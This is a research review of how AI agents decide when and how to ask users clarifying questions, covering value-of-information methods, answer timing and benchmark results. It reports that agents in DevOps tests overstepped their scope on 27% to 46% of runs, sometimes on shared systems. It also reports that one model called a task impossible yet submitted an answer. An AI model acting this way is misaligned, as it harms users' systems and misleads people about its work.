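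Information gain doesn't measure how much an answer is worth. For both the salary report and the newsletter, the agent assigns the two teams probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so asking which team the user means gains 0.88 bits. But before subtracting the points lost by asking, the answer is worth 9 points for the salary report and 0.6 for the newsletter. Information gain can also put questions in the wrong order. If the user is equally likely to prefer any of four greetings, asking about the greeting gains 2 bits, more than twice as much as asking about the team. An agent that could ask only one question and chose it by information gain would get the greeting right but still send the salaries to the wrong team 30% of the time.

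Information gain is a reasonable guide when all mistakes are equally bad and the task is just to identify the right option, as in a guessing game. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that it is a special case of the value-of-information rule, in which asking carries no penalty and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to what the user wants.

The agent REVOIR estimates how much an answer to a clarifying question would improve the result, while REIGN is the same agent but uses information gain instead. Both were tested on ambiguous factual questions, and a language model graded the agents' answers from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and another version that asked until its uncertainty was low enough gave answers about as correct as REVOIR's, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

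With the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the agents depended on the limit on how many words the user could read and write per message without penalty. With a tight limit, the agents asked roughly two questions each. With the loosest limit, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions and scored 0.553, while REIGN asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. The scores hardly differ, but REIGN kept asking after the answers had stopped improving the result.

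### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the rule into a procedure that needs no training. At each turn it works as follows:

1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It writes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts what the user would answer under each possibility. In an animal-guessing game, it goes through the list of animals and marks each one "yes", "no" or "maybe". The total probability of the animals marked "yes" is then the chance of that answer.
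4. For each possible answer, the model restates its probabilities as though the user had given that answer. The program works out the best action under the new probabilities.
5. The program calculates the net value of each question. If the best one is above zero, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

The researchers tested this on four kinds of task:

| Task | What the agent must find | Score |
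|---|---|---|
| Animal guessing | One of 100 animals | 1 if right |
| Medical diagnosis | One of 15 diseases, based on real doctor–patient chats | 10 if right |
| Flight choice | Which of three flights a user will prefer, given five earlier choices | The user's hidden rating |
| Online shopping | A product that fits a request with details removed | 0 to 1, judged by GPT-4o |

Dong and colleagues compared their method with four simpler policies. One never asked, one asked a fixed number of questions, one let the model judge when it was ready, and one asked until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. They tested all of them with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using several different penalties for asking a question. For the policies that needed a number or a threshold, they used whichever setting scored best at each penalty, which a developer facing a new task wouldn't know. They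 report that their method matched or beat the best of these policies in 18 of 20 conditions.

Their detailed results are somewhat less favourable. In the main tables, which combine the two guessing tasks into one score, there are 12 combinations of model, task and cost, and the method falls short in three. With GPT-4.1 and cheap questions, a fixed number of questions scored 14.40 on the guessing tasks, compared with 14.14. With the same model and dearer questions, never asking scored 0.54 on the shopping task, compared with 0.52. With Gemini on the same task and at the same cost, a confidence threshold scored 0.51, compared with 0.50. A separate test with Gemini on the guessing tasks covered a wider range of costs:

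| Cost per question | Best simpler policy | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Fixed number | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

An agent that follows the rule can always choose to act immediately, so with accurate estimates it should do at least as well on average as an agent that never asks. Unless the result in the last row is due to chance, the model must have overestimated how much its questions would help.

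Dong and colleagues picked out an example that shows the value-of-information method working as intended. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05 points. After eight questions in the animal game, the agent was only 55% sure of its guess, but another question was worth no more than the penalty, so the agent stopped and guessed correctly. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold took 17 questions to reach the same answer. In the medical case, the threshold agent stopped at 90% confidence with the wrong diagnosis. A correct diagnosis was worth 10 points, so the remaining 10% of doubt left up to 1 point to gain, twenty times the penalty for a question. The value-of-information agent kept asking and changed its diagnosis.

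In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini didn't weigh all this up without being given a formula. When they had it reason for longer before each step, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. They suggest that the model spent the extra reasoning on composing an answer rather than on working out whether it needed to know more.

### How the estimates can fail

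The procedure relies on the model's stated probabilities, and Matsnev's tests showed how inflated these can be. Suppose the agent with the salary report says it is 98% sure of team A when 70% would be accurate. It calculates that acting is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9, so it sends the email. At 70%, acting is worth only 1. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

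An agent can also misjudge a question's value when it restates its probabilities after imagining an answer. The proof that free information never hurts requires the revised beliefs to average out to the original ones, and a language model's revisions may not. Suppose the agent considers a pointless question and becomes 80% sure of team A whatever reply it imagines. Acting at 80% is worth 4 points instead of 1, so the agent asks the question expecting to gain 3 points, but it learns nothing from the answer.

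Someone also has to supply the utilities. Dong and colleagues' method replaces the threshold with a penalty per question and a score for every outcome. The experimenters chose both, although the paper describes the method as parameter-free. Rough numbers are often enough. An agent that is 70% sure of the team should ask whenever the utility of a mistake is below about 6.7, so scoring the mistake of sending salaries to the wrong team at −20 or −200 leads to the same decision. But the agent must recognize that this mistake is much worse than a misdirected newsletter. The experiments hardly tested that ability, because a wrong diagnosis scored zero rather than a negative number.

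The burden a question places on the user is just as hard to quantify. Dong and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome, although a user's tenth is probably more tiresome than the first. The burden also depends on what else the user is doing, and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several agents competing for one person's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method into a gate that compared a question's information gain with a threshold. Compared with unlimited questions, the gate placed a slightly higher burden on users in customer-service tasks and a slightly lower one in research tasks.

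Two simplifications that keep the calculation manageable can together make an agent skip useful questions. Dong and colleagues allow only closed answers and look just one question ahead. Suppose there are four equally likely teams, the right one is still worth 10 and a wrong one −20, and sending nothing is worth 0. Guessing would yield −12.5, so the agent would rather send nothing. A yes-or-no question would narrow the choice to two teams, but guessing between them would still yield −5. The agent would send nothing either way, so it judges the question worthless and gives up. A second question would have identified the team, for a total of 10 − 2 = 8 after subtracting 1 for each question. Asking "Which team?" would have been better still. REVOIR removes the first restriction by simulating replies in free text, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that it too looks only one step ahead.

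Dong and colleagues also treat the task as over once the agent acts, but users often reply to a result by saying what is wrong with it. REVOIR can count such a correction as information. In the tests with Llama 3.1 8B, when users could correct its answers, REVOIR needed only two to four questions and corrections in total and scored slightly higher than it had without corrections. Every other method needed more questions and corrections combined than it had needed questions when users could not correct it. Relying on corrections makes sense when the user can reject an answer with little harm done, but it would be a poor policy for the salary report.

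An agent can only calculate the value of asking about possibilities it has thought of, so the hardest problem is a user who wants something else. The guessing tasks avoided this problem because the right animal or disease was always among the options. REVOIR has the model propose its own possibilities and revise them during the conversation, so the results depend on how good those proposals are. In a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences, or 56.0% when it could see examples of other users' preferences.

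A last change to the salary illustration shows how this can reverse the choice between a question and a preview. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user, on seeing the draft, would want the salary figures taken out, whichever team it is for. Leaving them in would be as bad as choosing the wrong team. The agent hasn't thought of this, so it still calculates 9 for asking about the team and 7.2 for a preview, and it asks. But the answer settles only the team, so asking really yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) − 1 = 6. A preview exposes both problems. The draft is right in both respects with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and if the user catches and corrects 80% of the faulty drafts, the preview yields

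0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20)) − 1 ≈ 6.8.

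## When during a task to ask

An agent may take dozens of actions and could ask a question before any of them. Asking at the start can prevent wasted work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. But some gaps in a request only appear after work begins. If a folder holds two versions of a report, the agent has to open the folder before it can ask which one to send.

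### Supplying the answer at fixed points

Gulati and colleagues measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. They took 84 tasks with missing details from the set that Pu and colleagues built. They disabled the ask tool and inserted the missing detail partway through the run as a user message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

The researchers used 36 tool-use tasks from MCP-Atlas, 30 office tasks from TheAgentCompany and 18 software issues from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the MCP-Atlas tasks. For each model and task, the researchers counted how many actions the model took on average with full instructions. They then inserted the answer after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. They also ran each task with full instructions and with no answer. With three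 attempts per condition, this came to 6,048 runs.

The table gives pass@3 for the tasks where timing could make a visible difference.

| Missing detail | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
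| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal was almost as good as full instructions if it came 10% of the way through the task. About three-quarters of the benefit was gone by 30%, and all of it by 70%. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action.

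Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs, such as which file to use, keep their value until about halfway through a task. The MCP-Atlas results support this only weakly, since an answer 30% or 50% of the way through raised pass@3 by just 0.03. This benefit faded about as fast as the benefit of answers about goals, but it was smaller from the start. SWE-Bench Pro provides better evidence, because an answer at the halfway point still raised pass@3 from 0.63 to 0.79.

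Their results don't support their further claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The clearest sign of harm is the drop from 0.33 to 0.25 for very late input answers on MCP-Atlas, which amounts to about two of the 28 combinations of task and model. Late goal answers there made no difference, and on SWE-Bench Pro even the latest answers in the table were better than none. However, some of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks took a single action with full instructions, so all five "timings" fell after that action. This makes late answers look more useful than they probably are.

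The other results provide little evidence about timing. On TheAgentCompany, pass@3 never rose above 0.29, even with full instructions. For constraints on MCP-Atlas, pass@3 was 0.12 both with full instructions and with no answer, so there was no benefit that a delay could reduce.

### Why late answers lose value

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by how much of the work already depends on the missing detail. If V(t) is the value of an answer at time t and C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the detail, then

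V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

If six of an agent's first ten actions relied on a guess about the goal, the user's answer about that goal retains at most 40% of its original value. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and the models chose JSON, a format meant for programs. When they learned early that the user wanted CSV, they produced it from the start. When the answer came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and when it came 90% of the way through, all three had already finished in the wrong format. Missing information about inputs can cause less trouble, because an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can often find it by looking through the database.

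The inequality sets only an upper limit on an answer's value. An answer can do harm when an agent damages acceptable work while trying to apply it. In one office task, the user wanted a budget report with all figures in thousands. Agents that learned this halfway through tried to rescale the figures they had already written. Some introduced rounding errors and inconsistent formatting, and scored lower than agents that never learned of the rule.

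Late answers also waste effort. Some of the actions an agent takes before the answer don't appear in a run with full instructions. From the earliest answers to the latest, the share of such actions among all those taken before the answer rose from 0% to 22% on TheAgentCompany and from 38% to 53% on MCP-Atlas. These figures are upper limits on the wasted effort, since some of the extra actions were searches that found useful information.

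The researchers used Kendall's τ to test whether the pattern was the same across models. It is 1 when two models rank a set of results identically and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Pairs of models scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on TheAgentCompany and between 0.34 and 0.67 across all three benchmarks. Gulati and colleagues take this as evidence that the best time for an answer depends mainly on the task. But they ranked success rates for each combination of task and timing, so two models would agree if the same tasks were hard for both. Agreement was also strongest on TheAgentCompany, where timing made the least difference.

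In 300 further runs on TheAgentCompany, the agents had a tool for asking questions and a prompt warning them that details might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On MCP-Atlas, answers about the goal had lost most of their value by that stage of a run. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in agents' questions, and it flagged poor timing in no more than 4% of the runs that contained questions. A question halfway through a run may look reasonable in the transcript, which doesn't show how the run would have gone with an earlier answer.

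### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent may miss many gaps if it asks everything at the start, even if doing so avoids late answers that have lost value. To test how much an agent could ask about from the request alone, Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 their database tasks and an ask tool, but no way to inspect the database, run queries or read the notes on how the business defines its terms. The agent asked about 11% of the planted gaps, compared with 63% when it had full access.

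For example, one request depends on an "overall" rating, but the database has seven columns with similar names. The agent has no reason to think the request is unclear until it sees the columns. Contradictions showed the smallest drop, since both conflicting statements were often in the request itself.

The 11% probably understates what an agent could learn by asking first in ordinary work, because the annotators planted gaps that an agent would discover while exploring. The simulated user also rejected broad questions, so an agent that asked in general terms how to measure ratings might have received no answer.

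Search tasks have the same difficulty. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built 211 multi-step questions containing 463 ambiguities. For instance, a description in a question might fit several films, and the agent discovers this only when its search returns all of them. If it picks the wrong film, the later steps build on that mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 57% of the steps but answered only 40% of the questions correctly. Agents that kept searching when they should have asked often did worse than agents that guessed outright.

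### Asking before building or throughout

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared asking before the main work with asking throughout. It used 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs from Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent had to build a new program from an incomplete request and could question a simulated client who knew the full requirements. In one version, the agent had to finish its questions before it wrote any code. In the other, it could alternate between asking and coding. The table shows the share of tasks on which the program passed every test.

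| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions throughout | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

This is surprising, because an agent that may ask at any time can still ask everything first. Li and colleagues suggest that each new answer changed the agent's plans, until it confused assumptions it had dropped with the current requirements. Their explanation is supported by the fact that agents that asked throughout also did worse when questioned about what the client wanted. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 59% instead of 72%, and GLM-5.3 Flash 51% instead of 73%. Both are cheap models that scored below most of the others in the study, and a stronger model might keep better track of changes.

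The result is compatible with the database test, because Li and colleagues' agents could inspect the client's files before and between questions. Li and colleagues prompted the agents to base questions on what they had found and not to begin with a general questionnaire about the whole project. An agent therefore seems to do best if it investigates first, then asks questions, and only then starts building.

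Agents can still stop asking too soon. Across nine models, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements by the time the agents began coding. Some requirements may emerge later, whatever the agent asks. In the real conversations behind the tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the recorded period. Clients may have formed some of the rest only after seeing early work.

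### Several agents and one person

Unlike the work discussed so far, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* considers a user who can't always answer at once. In its mathematical model, several agents share one person's attention, and each has its own task with one missing detail. In each period, an agent can either search existing records for that detail or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one question at a time. While waiting for a reply, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The aim is to minimize the total penalty for delays, searches, sending questions and answering them.

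Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the detail. If the chance that they contain it is p, and a search finds a recorded detail with probability α, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, but after four failures the next has a 4% chance. An agent with no other work should therefore ask after a certain number of failed searches, which depends on the costs. In one example from the paper, the agent should ask immediately if sending a question costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8.

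The main result for a single agent is that having other work to do can be a reason to ask sooner. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the detail and one search is enough to find out. The person is available half the time, a search costs 0.1, and sending a question, answering it and each period of delay cost 1 each. The expected costs are then:

| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
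| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent choosing a supplier, for example, may not know the latest acceptable delivery date. If it still has to calculate each supplier's total price, it should ask the manager now and do the calculation while it waits. If it has finished everything else, it should check earlier orders first. The manager has a 75% chance of having to answer a question when the calculation remains, compared with 50% when it doesn't, so asking few questions isn't always a sign of a well-designed agent. Asking early saves waiting time here, whereas in Gulati and colleagues' tests an early answer prevented mistakes. The model leaves out such mistakes because its agents never act on a guess.

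When several questions are waiting, the best one to answer first depends on all of them. In the paper's example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the missing detail in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. But if a task C is added whose detail isn't in any record, the person should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime and leave the person free for C. No method that scores each question separately can get both cases right.

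Calculating the best schedule becomes impractical as tasks are added, so the researchers propose an approximation. It solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, then adds up the delays that the tasks in each pair cause each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its schedules were on average 0.07% worse than the optimum. They were 18% to 31% better than those from three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task without searching. They were just 1.1% better than those from a more careful policy that ignored only the competition for the person's attention, but this advantage rose to 12% with 48 tasks.

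The researchers also tested the method with GPT-6.1 Sol agents, which worked on groups of four purchasing tasks and could ask questions of a scripted person who always answered correctly. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the method saved an average of 11% compared with the policy that ignored competition. The saving varied widely across the ten groups, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the method saved nothing. The agents made no mistakes, and the policy decided when they should ask, so the experiment tested the schedule rather than the model's judgement.

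The method also needs estimates of how often the person will be available and how likely a search is to succeed. With wrong estimates, the average cost was at most 0.74% above the optimum, but for individual sets of tasks it was as much as 10% above. People also tend to check in for a while and answer several questions together, which the model doesn't allow for. The researchers point out that, in that case, agents should have their questions ready when the person arrives.

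## How often agents ask too little or too much

Counting an agent's questions isn't enough to judge whether it asks well. An agent that asks on every task catches the important gaps, but it also interrupts people whose instructions were clear. An agent that never asks seems efficient, but its work can have mistakes that only show up when someone checks it. To measure both under-asking and over-asking, researchers have to know which missing details mattered and which questions were unnecessary. In most studies, they know this because they deliberately created the gaps in the instructions.

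### Gaps that an agent cannot guess its way past

HiL-Bench, which Elfeki and colleagues released in April 2026, is the most direct test of whether agents ask too little. Half of its 300 tasks involve programming, and in the other half an agent answers an ordinary-language question by writing a database query. Most tasks contain three to five planted gaps. The agent has its usual tools and can also ask a simulated human questions.

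Each gap had to meet seven criteria. It had to be realistic, and leaving it open had to make the result wrong. It needed one exact answer, such as a particular separator with no spaces around it. The agent had to be unable to guess that answer, find it in the task's files or infer it from the answer to another gap. The gap also had to concern something a reasonable engineer would think about. The rule against guessing excluded common defaults, such as three retries after a failed connection, because an experienced developer would get them right without asking. Human reviewers checked each task in five or six rounds.

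Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, simulates the human. It compares each question with the planted gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". It rejects broad questions, and if a question covers several gaps, it gives the answer to only one. When the researchers compared its decisions with people's, 97% of the questions it accepted were valid, and it accepted 91% of the valid ones.

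The main score, Ask-F1, applies the F1 formula to two shares:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked,

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task.

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Recall is 80% but precision is only 8%, so Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. The ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

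The table gives pass@3 with all the answers supplied and with the ask tool, followed by the measures of asking.

| Tasks | Model | Full information | Ask tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 19% | 1.0 |
| Database | GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 29% | 1.7 |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 53% | 6.6 |
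| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 4.5 |
| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 36% | 1.5 |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 38% | 1.8 |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 42% | 2.7 |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 28% | 4.7 |

Every model missed most of the gaps in the coding tasks, and none came close to its success rate with full information. But the pass rates understate the agents' judgement on individual gaps, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. The database tasks have about four gaps each. If an agent had an independent 62% chance of resolving each one, it would resolve all four in 0.62⁴, or about 15%, of attempts. It would do so in at least one of three attempts 38% of the time, which matches Claude Opus 4.6's score. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives 34%, which also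 matches its score. The two GPT models passed more database tasks than this predicts, so their successful questions were probably concentrated in a few tasks.

Elfeki and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failures by cause. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and proceeded confidently on wrong assumptions. In one database task, according to the notes, a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the production database, but GPT-5.4 Pro based its query on it anyway.

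Claude Opus 4.6 explored for much longer than the other models, using up to five times as much text. It sometimes wrote that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that detecting uncertainty and resolving it are separate skills. That is plausible, but the figure they emphasize, 45% of one category of failures, represents nine runs in which the agent had no ask tool. With the tool, the figure was eight runs out of 20.

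Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on the database tasks, and more than half of them were irrelevant. With the ask tool, the model was less likely to stall before the decisive step, but it then often took the wrong step.

An agent can ask too many questions and still fail to ask about much of what is missing. On the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked more questions than there were gaps, yet it left almost two-thirds of the gaps unresolved. On the database tasks, the same model asked the best-aimed questions, which weakens the researchers' claim that each model family asks questions in a consistent way across both kinds of work.

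### When the missing detail may not matter

Every HiL-Bench task requires several questions, so the test can't show whether an agent would avoid asking questions when it didn't need to. LHAW, which Pu and colleagues released in February 2026, includes tasks that agents can complete without asking. In trials of its 285 shortened tasks, agents always failed on 121, had mixed results on 94 and reliably worked out the missing information on the other 70.

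The table shows pass@3 on the 100 shortened tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. The last column is the rise in pass@3, in percentage points, divided by the number of questions asked across all runs.

| Model | Full instructions | Detail missing | Detail missing, ask tool | Runs with a question | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
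| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. It asked questions in nearly every run, so it must have asked some on most of the 20 tasks that agents could reliably complete without an answer. A language model that reviewed the questions found needless ones in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions, compared with 8% to 22% for the other models. It also found that GPT-5.2 misread the user's reply in 30% of those runs, more often than any other model.

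On software issues, however, the model that asked most gained most. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its pass@3 rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Whether GPT-5.2 asks too much overall depends on how much an interruption burdens the user, which the study did not measure.

Gain per question is a poor substitute for that burden, because an agent can score well by asking very little. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest figure in the study, 0.24, on simulated office tasks, where it asked questions in only 18% of runs and its pass@3 rose by less than 5 points. The measure also includes differences between runs that are unrelated to questions. Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing on the software issues, but its average score for partial progress was 7 points higher when it had the ask tool.

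Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks less when a question would be more disruptive. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the MCP-Atlas tasks with different descriptions of the user added to its prompt. Without asking any questions, it completed an average of 39.3% of the checkpoints in these tasks.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Checkpoints completed |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 56.0% |
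| No description | 186 | 62.6% |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |

The agent asked a third fewer questions when the prompt described a busy user, and it lost some useful answers as a result. When the prompt didn't describe the user, the agent asked 62 more questions than it did for the busy user and scored 6.6 points higher. When the prompt described a waiting user, it asked another 80 questions but gained only 2.3 more points. Those 80 questions added much less per question than the 62 did, so the agent had some ability to drop the least useful questions first. It asked about once per run when the missing detail was critical and the user was waiting, and about once in five runs when the detail was unimportant and the user was busy.

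### Work that looks finished

When an agent guesses, the result can look complete. Wen and colleagues studied this in deep research agents, whose reports had sound citations even when they answered the wrong question. The researchers rewrote questions from three benchmarks in four ways: they removed limits such as time and place, replaced technical terms with general ones, removed preferences about the answer, or did all three. They did not tell the agents that anything might be missing.

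The table shows how the agents responded to questions from which the researchers had removed everything they could, with the range across the three benchmarks:

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

On these questions, the reports' scores for meeting the original need fell by 60% to 65% on one benchmark and by 26% to 53% on the other two. Scores generally fell more when the questions lacked limits or technical terms than when they lacked preferences. One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

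Some of the agents that "noticed nothing" had no need to ask. When the researchers removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema, DR Tulu's report still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score. Agents may also ask rarely because of the products they are built for. DR Tulu's public demo doesn't allow follow-up messages, so an agent built for it would have little use for a question.

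A misdirected command can do more harm than a misdirected report, because it can delete something rather than just waste the reader's time. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 tasks in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. The tasks include deleting old versions of code and undoing a faulty release, and each is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. The researchers wrote each instruction in 32 ways, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether the action would affect a contained system or one that other people depended on.

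Five combinations of model and harness attempted all 2,208 instructions in sealed test environments, where they were allowed to act without confirmation. A program compared each environment before and after the run. It recorded a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more, and an overstep if the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstep | Asked a question |
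|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 28% | 38% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 27% | 45% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25% | 32% | 11% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 16% | 33% | 32% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 37% | 46% | 2% |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent stopped after an analysis or a plan. Across all runs, 27% to 46% crossed a boundary. The paper's summary gives a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it includes only the runs in which the agent acted.

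An unclear target did the most harm. The agents' actions were safe 68% of the time when an instruction fully identified the target, but only 9% of the time when it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but they hardly responded to the stakes, acting in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. An agent that weighed the value of information would need to be much surer of the target before acting on a shared system.

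The harness also affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because Codex offers a clearer way to ask, but they did not test this separately.

Even when the instruction named the target in full, 31% of actions went beyond the permitted scope, so vague wording doesn't account for every overstep. The rate was especially high for tasks involving shared settings, where an agent may identify the right target and still change something that affects others. Nobody answered the agents' questions in the study, so it doesn't show how often an answer would have led to the right action.

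### Agents under instruction to ask

The obvious remedy for agents that ask too little is to tell them to ask. DiscoBench, a test of search agents, tried this by running models with two prompts. The neutral prompt did not mention ambiguity, and the guided one told the agent to look for it and ask when necessary. Most of the test questions are in Chinese. Each question has one to three ambiguous steps among clear ones, and some of the ambiguities are factual errors in the question. When the agent asks about an ambiguous step, a simulated user gives it a clue.

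With the neutral prompt, agents asked far too little. The questions contained 2.2 ambiguities on average, but even Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which asked the most, sought clarification only 0.84 times per question. It also had the highest accuracy, at 43%. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 times per question and got 12% right. When models did ask, 79% to 95% of their clarifying questions were accurate, so their main fault was asking too rarely.

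The guided prompt improved models' detection of ambiguity more than their accuracy. Across the ten models with valid results under both prompts, Tao and colleagues found that the average F1 for detecting ambiguity rose from 45% to 65%, while accuracy on the full questions rose only from 29% to 34%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 41% to 53%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked for clarification almost twice as often but got slightly fewer questions right (38.9%, down from 39.8%), although it completed more of the individual steps.

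The prompt in SWE-Clar, the test based on freelance software projects, goes further and requires agents to clarify the important details before they write any code. Agents can ask as many questions as they like, and a second language model checks each of the simulated client's replies for accuracy before the agent sees it. Even under these favourable conditions, the nine models delivered fully working software on only 39% to 67% of the 100 projects. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. The differences between these three are within the margin of error, and GPT-6 Astra may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to help build the tasks and tests.

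To find out what the agents had understood, Li and colleagues gave each one a separate exam of 512 questions about what the clients wanted. Models that scored higher also tended to deliver more working projects. Across the models, the software met 86% to 91% of the requirements that the agent had explained correctly, and 34% to 68% of those it had got wrong. Even when the client had fully disclosed a hidden requirement, agents explained it incorrectly 3% to 6% of the time.

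Poor questions did not cause all the failed projects. GPT-5.6 Luna failed about half as often when it was given the full requirements as when it had to ask for them, so difficulties with the programming itself could account for about half of its failures.

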